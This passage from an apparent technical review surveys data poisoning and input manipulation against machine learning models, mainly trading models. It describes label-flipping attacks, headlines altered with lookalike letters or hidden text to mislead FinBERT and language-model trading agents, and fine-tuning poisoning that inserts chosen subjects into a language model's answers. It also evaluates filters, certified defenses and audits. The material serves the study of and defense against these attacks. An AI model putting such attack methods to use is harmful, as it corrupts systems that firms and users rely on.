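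Frequent retraining can also let the damage build up slowly. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Zhan and colleagues in which an attacker added a few malicious examples at every update. The model misclassified none of the test points after the first round, 0.73% after the tenth and 30% after the fifteenth. The experiment used artificial points on a plane, so it shows only that serious damage can be delayed, not how long the delay would last in a trading model.

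### An experiment that poisons the training data

In *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models*, Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues (2022) poisoned the training data of a trading model and measured the result in dollars. The model was a small neural network that took 30 days of changes in Google's share price as input and output "buy" or "sell" based on its prediction of the price 14 days later. They used daily prices from 2006 to 2018, training the model on the years up to 2014 and testing it on the rest.

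The attack was label flipping, with the examples chosen by profit:

1. The attacker trains a model on the clean data.
2. The attacker simulates trading on the training data and records the profit from each 30-day window.
3. The attacker takes the 10% of windows that earned the least, swaps their "buy" and "sell" labels, and trains a new model on the altered set.

The windows with the biggest losses are probably those in which the clean model mispredicted a large move. Swapping the label marks that wrong prediction as correct, so the new model learns to repeat it. Gallagher and colleagues chose 10% because about that share of the windows was disproportionately unprofitable.

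In the trading simulation, the clean model made $2,748 and the poisoned model lost $915. Accuracy fell only slightly, as did the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely predictions and labels agree and is designed for classes of unequal size. Both scores count a wrong prediction the same whether the price then moves by one dollar or fifty. Gallagher and colleagues give this as a likely reason profit and accuracy diverged, and add that they had picked the least profitable windows rather than the least accurate ones.

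The damage did show up in log loss, which rose from 2.65 to 5.8. But log loss and profit won't always change together, because log loss depends on how confident the model was in its errors, while profit depends on how far the price moved.

Zeng and colleagues write in their survey that this attack "increases losses by more than 130%". That wording is misleading because the clean model made an overall profit. Profit fell by $3,663, which is 133% of what the clean model earned.

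The result supports the argument about large moves, but it comes from one stock and few independent test periods. Windows that start one day apart share almost all their data, so the test period contains only about 50 to 75 non-overlapping 14-day periods. The two models also started from different random parameters, and Gallagher and colleagues don't report repeated training runs that would show how much profit varies without poison. They also don't mention trading costs.

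The attacker also needs extensive access. Gallagher and colleagues call the attack "white-box", meaning that the attacker can see inside the model, and suggest that a malicious employee or a network breach could provide that access. An outsider would find it harder to supply wrong labels to a trading model than to a spam filter, because a trading firm can calculate its labels from recorded prices. The outsider would have to corrupt the price history or the firm's label file.

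### Attacks on systems already in use

Most experiments on trading systems alter the prices, news or stored records that a trained system uses while it runs, rather than its training data. They show what errors can cost, but they are not evidence that anyone has poisoned a trading model.

The term "data poisoning" can obscure this difference. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Autoregressive Models* (2016) describes attacks that change the starting values a forecaster enters into a fixed model. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) describes attacks on teams of language models that trade together, and it also appears to use "data poisoning" to mean false inputs.

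Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, measured the cost of manipulated headlines. Their system combined a price forecast with FinBERT, a language model that rates financial news as positive or negative. Trading ten large US stocks in a simulation that started with $1 million, it returned 19.22% over 14 months. The attacker could alter headlines about one stock on one day only, in one of two ways:

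- Replacing letters in the company's name with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, so that the system failed to match the headline to the stock. This reduced the final return by an average of 3.67 percentage points, or about $36,700.
- Adding text about "losses and layoffs" that a web page hides from human readers, so that good news seemed bad. This reduced the return by an average of 3.18 points.

The worst case for both methods was an attack on Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024, which lowered returns by 17.7 percentage points. (The abstract calls this a fall in annual returns, but the results give it for the whole 14 months.) The system still made a profit of about 1.5%. Rizvani and colleagues argue that owners would probably not notice such an attack, because they see only what the system earned, not what it would have earned with genuine headlines.

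One altered day can have a large effect because the changed trade leaves the system with different amounts of cash and stock, which alters many later trades. The effect can also be positive, as when altering NVIDIA headlines on 29 February 2024 raised the final return by 4.58 points. Part of the average loss may therefore reflect good luck in the original run. If that run's 19.22% return was better than the system would usually achieve, almost any change to its later trades would tend to lower it. Testing random changes to the same headlines would show how much of the loss is due to the attack itself.

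The damage also depended on the language model. The lookalike letters changed the final return by an average of 0.5 points in either direction with OpenAI's o3, compared with 4.46 points with FinBERT. But without an attack, the system returned 16.8% with o3, 2.4 points less than with FinBERT.

*SAMLAF*, a summary of Apruzzese and Rizvani's research project, describes a similar test with prices. Their system traded 38 stocks and returned 25% over two simulated years. They slightly altered the data for one stock on one day and repeated this for each day of the simulation. In the examples they show, the system's price predictions hardly changed, but one different trade affected all the later ones. The final return was lower than normal in over 60% of cases, though still positive in the examples shown. Random changes to the trades would lower the return in about half the cases, so this is only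 modest evidence that such errors do systematic harm.

The studies from 2020 and 2021 measured prediction accuracy, not money lost. Goldblum and colleagues attacked models that forecast whether prices would go up, go down or change little over the next ten seconds. Without an attack, the models were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A simulated attacker cut one network's accuracy on Ford shares from 36.6% to 7.2% by adding orders to the public list of offers to buy and sell. This took about $24,000 in capital, and the attacker's own trades cost less than $1 on average.

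Nehemya and colleagues changed the prices fed to their three networks by 0.02%, or 2 basis points, in a pattern prepared in advance. The networks then predicted a rise more than 92% of the time on average. Half of the test examples were rises and half were falls, so a network that does this can be right on at most 58% of them, down from about 67%. With illustrative moves of 10 basis points and a cost of 2 per trade, this drop in accuracy would turn a profit of 1.4 basis points per trade into a loss of at least 0.4. The attack worked less well in a week of February 2018 when the market fell sharply, so the damage can vary with market conditions.

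Newer systems let a language model make the trading decisions. In *TradeTrap* (2025), the attacker added invented trades to the file in which such a system records its holdings. One system's total return fell from 7.81% to 1.88%, and another's fell from 0.99% to −0.17%. Judging by the annualized figures, the test lasted only about a month, which is too short to show how much the attack would reduce returns over a year. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) fed false information to trading systems built on several language models. The attacks succeeded in 45% of tests against GPT-5 and 44% against the older GPT-4o. These tests used five of the strongest attacks, so an ordinary false story would probably succeed less often.

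### Evidence of real losses

Traders have lost money because of false information. In 2000, a fake press release cut the value of Emulex, a technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). Rizvani and colleagues also mention billion-dollar losses after hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account. Both cases involved false news that misled the market at the time, not tampering with a model's training data.

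None of the works discussed here gives evidence of real trading losses from data poisoning. Gallagher and colleagues simulated their losses, and the data-poisoning studies that Zeng and colleagues review are experiments. FINOS, an industry group for open-source software in finance, warns that attackers could mislead trading models that keep learning from new data, or corrupt the market data that firms buy from outside suppliers. It doesn't cite a case of either.

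Such losses may still have occurred. A firm may be unable to tell poisoning from a bad year, and one that did discover it would have little reason to tell its competitors. When Rizvani and colleagues surveyed 27 people who work in financial technology, 24 thought it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could lead an AI system to make a wrong trade. But the question was about news rather than training data, and respondents were giving their opinions rather than describing something they had experienced.

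### Would risk limits and human traders stop the losses?

Firms can limit how much a trading system may hold or lose, and people can switch it off. These controls may stop a poisoned model before it does serious damage.

Wang and Saxena's simulations support this for sudden losses. All three language models they tested sold their whole position in a stock after one fake headline. In a simulated market with 400 trading systems that behaved this way, the headline caused a crash in every run. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks did not start in any of the 300 runs with the fake headline. Automatic halts and strict loss limits prevented the crash when they operated outside the language model.

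However, many published designs lack such limits. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic trading systems, seven of which had released their code. None of the seven enforced a limit on losses or holdings outside the language model. Professional firms may have better controls, though Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of US banks had no way to shut down a faulty AI model or no procedure for reporting its failures.

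Risk limits are less effective against a slow loss. A stop-loss order closes a trade once it has lost a set amount, which makes the largest losses smaller. But if the price is then as likely to recover as to fall further, closing the trade doesn't change the average result. Prices can also jump past the limit when important news arrives, which is when many of the largest moves happen.

A firm can instead switch the system off once its total losses reach a set limit. This caps the damage, but a low limit would often stop a clean system too. In the illustrative example with large moves, the clean system would show a loss after 1,000 trades about 25% of the time, and the poisoned one would show a profit about 32% of the time. If the poison only reduced the average profit from 1.75 to 1.125 basis points, a loss limit would rarely distinguish the two systems, because both make money on average.

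Human supervision has similar limits. Goldblum and colleagues note that high-frequency systems trade too fast for anyone to intervene, and Nehemya and colleagues add that people can identify a change in such a system's behavior only afterwards. A reviewer has time to check each trade a slower system makes, but a wrong prediction is not a sign of poisoning because the clean model also makes many. In the example, a reviewer who checked every trade would find about 47 errors per 100 from the clean system and 47.5 from the poisoned one.

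## What data filtering, audits and trusted test sets can catch

Developers can rarely recognize poisoning from overall accuracy, just as a trading firm can rarely recognize it from profits. They have a better chance of catching it if they search the data for suspicious examples before training, or test the finished model on data the attacker couldn't reach.

### How four filters choose what to remove

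Jagielski and colleagues tried four existing filters against their subpopulation attack. Each looks for training examples that stand out, but in a different way.

**TRIM** trains a model on all the data and keeps the examples with the lowest losses. It then trains a new model on those examples, ranks the whole dataset by loss again, and repeats until the selection stops changing. The developer has to specify how many examples to drop.

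**SEVER** filters training data using each example's gradient, which is how training on that example would change the model's parameters. It finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, removes the examples whose gradients lie furthest along it, and retrains. A group of bad examples that all change the parameters in a similar way should stand out in that direction.

**Activation clustering** records the values that all examples with one label produce in the network's last hidden layer. It then sorts the examples into two clusters by these values and flags the smaller cluster.

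**Spectral signatures** also works on one label at a time. It gives each example a score:

score = [v · (h − average h)]²

Here h is the list of numbers the network uses to represent the example, and v is the direction in which these lists vary most. The filter removes the examples with the highest scores.

TRIM and SEVER were designed for availability attacks, and the other two filters for backdoors.

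### When honest examples look like outliers

These filters can fail when wrong labels outnumber correct ones in part of the data. Jagielski and colleagues illustrate this with three groups of 20 points, adding 30 mislabeled points to one group. A simple classifier trained on the data favored the wrong label in that group. TRIM then classified the group's genuine points as poisoned and removed them, which made the damage worse. SEVER gave similar results.

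Suppose the group has 30 poisoned points and 20 genuine ones, and the model gives the wrong label a probability of 60%, matching its share. The loss is 0.51 on each poisoned point and 0.92 on each genuine one. If the other groups have low losses, TRIM, set to remove 30 points, will remove all 20 genuine ones and only ten of the poisoned ones. With ten poisoned points instead of 30, the losses would be 1.10 and 0.41, and TRIM would remove the poisoned points. SEVER, which uses gradients, can make the same mistake because examples that the model gets wrong usually have larger gradients.

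Activation clustering and spectral signatures compare examples that share a label, so they would compare green cars mislabeled "bird" with real birds, which usually outnumber them. But the cars have no trigger in common, and the birds vary too. If the biggest difference among the examples is between birds in flight and birds on the ground, the filter may separate those two groups instead and flag thousands of correctly labeled pictures.

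A filter is also easier to mislead if it learns what is normal from the poisoned data. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) therefore analyzes detectors trained on independent data separately from those the attacker can also poison.

### How the filters performed

Jagielski and colleagues gave TRIM and SEVER the exact number of poisoned examples, which a real developer wouldn't know. The table shows the target damage, in percentage points, to four groups of faces at a poisoning rate of 200% of each group's original size. These results are for the model with only its last layer retrained.

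| Group | No filter | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

TRIM removed all the damage in the first group and none in the fourth. The groups were small, so the rise from 24 to 26 points may come from a single test image. Across all 12 results at three poisoning rates, average damage fell from 21.7 points to 9.4 with TRIM and 10.4 with SEVER. Part of that fall may be due to chance, because these were the worst-hit groups.

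TRIM sometimes worked even though wrong labels outnumbered correct ones by two to one within the group, probably because the network had also learned from correctly labeled faces outside the group. On film reviews, TRIM reduced the damage by only about 8% for the fully retrained model and not at all for the partly retrained one.

The backdoor filters did worse. The poisoning rate was 100% for faces and 200% for film reviews.

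| Data | Filter | Poison found | Training set removed | Target damage before | Target damage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 |
| Faces | Spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 |
| Film reviews | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 |
| Film reviews | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 |

On film reviews, spectral signatures caught less poison than removing 15% of the data at random would have on average. On faces, activation clustering removed all of the roughly 40 poisoned images, but it discarded about 1,800 images in total. The remaining 18.8 points of damage probably came from losing so much clean data, since no poison was left. That loss also raised the error on other faces by 3.8 points.

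### Cleaning with a few verified examples

A filter may do better if it has examples of the poison to compare with. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used 22 verified images from CIFAR-10: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a different dataset converts every image into 256 numbers. SAGE then scores each remaining training image by its similarity to the verified ones:

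poison score = sum of e<sup>τ × similarity</sup> over verified poisoned images / sum of e<sup>τ × similarity</sup> over all verified images

The similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and τ controls how much the closest matches count. If τ is 13, an image with a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.6 to the clean ones scores 0.83. SAGE removes every image that scores at least 0.5. Checking 50,000 images takes about four minutes, after half an hour of training that the developer does only once.

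The main tests used clean-label attacks meant to make a model misclassify one chosen image. The attacker altered 500 of the 50,000 training images. SAGE found an average of at least 480 of them in every setting and removed 769 to 995 images in total. The attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials without a defense and in at most 5% with SAGE. EPIC, a defense that needs no verified images, removed about 20,000 images when the model was trained from scratch but found fewer than 60 of the poisoned ones. On TinyImageNet, SAGE found only half the poisoned images, but the attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%.

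In those from-scratch tests, overall accuracy was about 5 points lower with SAGE than with no defense. The drop may come from differences in how the models were trained rather than from the removed images, because accuracy fell about as much with another defense that removed fewer than 250 images.

Other defenses that rely on verified data usually need more of it. Han, Atefi and colleagues list several that use 100 or 1,000 clean examples and one that uses 10,000. One detector that needs 100 clean images performed worse than random guessing when a single one of them was poisoned.

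SAGE's count of 22 images leaves out the images someone would have to check to find two poisoned ones. If 1% of the data is poisoned, an inspector would have to check 200 random images on average to find two, if they recognized every poisoned image they saw. But in one test, professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images that had altered pixels and correct labels. At that rate, the inspector would have to check about 1,400 images.

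The verified clean images also have to cover every class. When Han, Atefi and colleagues picked them at random instead of taking two per class, the number of clean images wrongly removed rose from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200. If a class has no verified clean example, its images have nothing to match and may look closest to the poison. Removing them could create a new victim class, but the researchers report only overall accuracy, which would hardly show it.

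The tests of SAGE also didn't cover label flipping or damage to a whole class or subpopulation. Label flipping would probably be difficult for SAGE to catch, because the score depends only on the image. A green car labeled "bird" looks just like one labeled "car", so SAGE might remove both. Comparing only images with the same label might solve this.

### Counting the labels that would change an answer

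Another approach measures, before any attack, how easily wrong labels could do harm. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) considers classifiers that separate two classes with a straight boundary. It defines the robustness of a test example as the smallest number of training labels an attacker would have to flip so that some such classifier fits all the resulting labels and gives the test example the attacker's chosen answer.

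They prove that finding this number is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently for large datasets. Their tool, RobustRange, calculates a range instead:

- For the upper limit, it adds many copies of the test example with the wrong label, trains a classifier, and counts the original training examples that the classifier gets wrong. Flipping those labels would be enough.
- For the lower limit, it divides the training data into small parts, solves the problem exactly in each one, and adds up the results.

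On 15 datasets, the average upper limit ranged from 1% to 31% of the training labels. In one case, flipping two labels out of about 1,400 could make a classifier read a handwritten 0 as a 4. However, training may not produce the classifier that makes this error. When the researchers flipped the labels the tool had identified in the digit data and retrained the model, it gave the attacker's answer only 17% of the time.

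The lower limits are less useful. On 11 of the 15 datasets, they averaged less than one label, so they guaranteed almost nothing. A developer could still run the tool on a few examples from each class to see where a small number of wrong labels might matter. This takes up to about six minutes per example and needs clean data to start with, so it can't show whether a dataset is already poisoned.

### Guarantees from separate partitions

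Some defenses come with a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training set into separate partitions, train one model on each, and let the models vote. Adding or removing one training example affects only one partition and can therefore change only one vote. The answer for a given input is safe from any attack that adds or removes up to this many examples:

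certified number = (votes for the winning class − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

The rule for breaking ties can lower this by one. If 35 of 50 models vote "truck" and 9 vote "car", the attacker can add any 13 examples without changing the answer. The certified number cannot exceed half the number of partitions, but more partitions leave each model with less data. The table shows this tradeoff on CIFAR-10.

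| What the attacker can do | Partitions | Overall accuracy without an attack | Changes tolerated on at least half of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or remove any examples | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Add or remove any examples | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Flip labels only | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| Flip labels only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

The results are better for label flips because every model can learn from all the images without their labels. The label-flip guarantee doesn't cover Jagielski and colleagues' attack, which adds images. Their strongest attack added at least 126, far more than the nine that the general guarantee covers.

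The guarantee applies to inputs from rare classes too, but the prediction it protects may be wrong. With 1,000 partitions of CIFAR-10, each model gets 50 labels, or about five per class. If one class had only 500 of the 50,000 labels, about 61% of the models would see no example of it and so could never vote for it. The ensemble would usually choose another class, and the certificate would show only that an attacker couldn't easily change that mistake. Levine and Feizi count only correct answers in their certified accuracy, but they report it for the whole test set, so it wouldn't reveal a class with no protection.

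Their results on traffic signs show how quickly accuracy can fall when each partition has too little data. The 43 classes had about 900 training images each. Raising the number of partitions from 50 to 100 cut overall accuracy from 89.2% to 55.9% and the number of changes tolerated from 20 to four. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports a similar problem with networks of linked items, where labels and links are scarce. When an attacker can poison both, about ten partitions is the practical limit, which leaves almost no certified accuracy against even one poisoned label or link.

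The problem may not be specific to this method. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the best learner needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defense can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. Suppose a learner needs ten examples of a group to recognize it. If the group makes up 10% of the data, the learner needs about 100 examples in total, so a training set of 50,000 could tolerate around 500 poisoned ones. If the group makes up 0.1%, the learner needs about 10,000, and the limit falls to around five. The conjecture is unproven and ignores constant factors, but it suggests that rare groups are harder to protect.

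Several later methods improve on the original. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses overlapping subsets of the data and raises the share of certified test images by up to 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The improvement in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to rare classes. The original certificate assumes that one flipped label can always change a model's vote, while the new method calculates how many flips each model can withstand. If ten models vote eight to two and changing any one vote takes 40 flips, the answer is safe from at least 119 flips, compared with two or three under the old assumption.

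With this method, ten partitions of CIFAR-10 tolerated up to 26.5% more label flips, at the median, than 1,000 partitions did under the old assumption. A class with 500 labels would have about 50 in each of ten partitions, compared with an average of 0.5 in each of 1,000. But the main results apply to theoretical networks of infinite width and cover only label flips.

Checking every example of a rare class might also help. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) considers attackers who can poison only certain classes, and treats the data from the other classes as known to be clean. A bank could check all 500 of its known frauds and train every model on all of them. An attacker could still add frauds labeled "honest", but each one would be in only one model's training data. Frauds would make up a far larger share of each model's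 training data than of real transactions, so the models might raise more false alarms.

Partitioning may require a developer to train and store thousands of models and run them all for every prediction, according to *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024). Smaller ensembles may still help in practice. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes attacks that try to insert a chosen subject into a language model's answers by poisoning 10% of its fine-tuning data. Using 20 models instead of one cut the success rate from 35.7% to 1.5% for Trump and from 24.3% to 1.6% for Starbucks. That much poison probably reached every partition, so the certificate can't explain the improvement.

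Levine and Feizi explain that *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* guarantees only overall accuracy, which would help little against an attack on one class.

### Building a trusted test set

A developer who can't remove all the poison can still test whether the model fails on a particular class. This requires a trusted test set, whose origin and labels someone has checked independently of the training data, so that the same poison can't corrupt the test labels. The developer should also choose the number of examples for each class instead of sampling at random, so that rare classes have enough to test.

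Labeling takes the most work. By the earlier calculation, detecting a five-point fall in any of 100 classes takes about 66,000 examples. If two people each spend 30 seconds checking every example, labeling takes 1,100 hours.

The way examples of a rare class are found can also bias a test set. Suppose a company builds its phishing test set from messages that its current filter flags. If the filter is poisoned, the phishing messages it misses will never enter the test set, and its measured recall will be 100%. Using customer complaints, or a random sample in which people read every message, would avoid this problem.

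A trusted test set can't detect harm to a group it doesn't include, such as the hidden class in a latent-class attack. It also becomes outdated, and an attacker who can read it may target a group it doesn't cover.

### Alarms for individual classes

An alarm that tracks only the lowest per-class recall can miss a drop in another class, so each class needs its own alarm based on that class's earlier recall.

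Checking many classes causes false alarms, and a second test can reduce the number of examples needed to avoid them. With 100 classes, the developer could first test about 360 examples of each and flag any class whose recall seems to have fallen, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm per class. This would flag about five unharmed classes. The developer would then collect about 530 new examples for each flagged class and apply a stricter threshold. The two tests take about 39,000 examples in total, instead of the 66,000 needed without the second test, for roughly the same chance of detecting a five-point fall.

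Correct labels can arrive late, as when a bank learns that a payment was fraudulent only after the customer complains weeks later. In the meantime, the bank can track how often the model predicts each class, which requires no labels. The clean fraud detector flagged 180 of 10,000 payments, while the poisoned one flagged 140, a fall of about three standard errors. However, a real decline in fraud could produce a similar fall, and this check would miss the attack if new false alarms replaced the missed frauds.

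### Searching for groups without a label

An alarm that tracks a whole class can't isolate a failure in part of that class. Automatic slice discovery looks for these failures by grouping test examples that the model represents similarly and ranking the groups by error rate, so the developer doesn't need to know in advance which group to check.

How often this works depends on the size and quality of the groups. Suppose an algorithm divides a test set into 100 equal groups, and poisoning lowers accuracy on one of them from 90% to 40%. The table shows the chance of detecting that drop with a threshold corrected for 100 tests.

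| Test examples per group | The group contains only attacked inputs | Half the group is attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 9% |
| 20 | 98% | 40% |

These figures assume that the developer knows the normal accuracy and forms the groups without looking at the model's errors. Grouping by errors would produce some groups with low accuracy by chance, so the developer would have to confirm them on new examples. Grouping by the model's predictions can also exaggerate the differences between groups, as in the chest X-ray study by Bissoto and colleagues.

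Slice discovery can't find a group that is missing from the test set, and it may scatter the attacked inputs across many groups if the network represents them differently from one another. Someone also has to look at the groups where the model does worst and decide what their members have in common.

### Comparing new models with old ones

Testing the old and new models on the same examples makes a real fall in accuracy easier to detect. The developer has to keep the old model and run both, which usually costs little compared with labeling.

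This comparison can also save labeling work. If the models disagree on 500 of 10,000 new messages, the developer needs to label only those 500 to see which model is right more often. Those 500 would include every message about a bank that the old filter classified as phishing and the new one classifies as promotional. To calculate the change in each class's recall, the developer still needs to estimate how many messages belong to that class.

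Comparing each model only with the one before it can miss gradual damage. Suppose a class loses two points of recall at each of ten updates. If consecutive models disagree on 10% of 250 test examples, each drop is only about one standard error. Comparing the latest model with the first would make the total loss of 20 points obvious, provided the developer had kept the first model. But if the first model was also trained on poisoned data, both models may make the same mistakes, and the comparison would miss the damage.

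### Tracing a failure to its source

Once a test has found a weak group, checking the labels of similar training examples works much better than checking labels at random. If 126 of about 25,000 training images are poisoned, a random audit of 500 would find two or three. Ordinary annotation errors at a rate of 1% would add another five, so the poison wouldn't stand out. But in a group where half the labels are wrong, checking ten images would reveal about five errors. The auditor has to search for similar images under every label, because the green cars labeled "bird" won't appear among the cars.

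Developers can check whether the errors share a source if they have records of where each example came from, who labeled it and when. They can then retrain without that source and see whether recall recovers. This helps with accidental mislabeling as well as attacks, but each source tested requires another training run. An attacker who spreads the poison across many accounts may leave no clear pattern, and an insider could alter the records.

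For data from the web, the records can include a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. If someone buys an expired domain and replaces a picture, the hash will no longer match. It also won't match if the site's owner resizes the picture, so strict checking discards some good data. A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, so a picture that was poisoned before then would pass.
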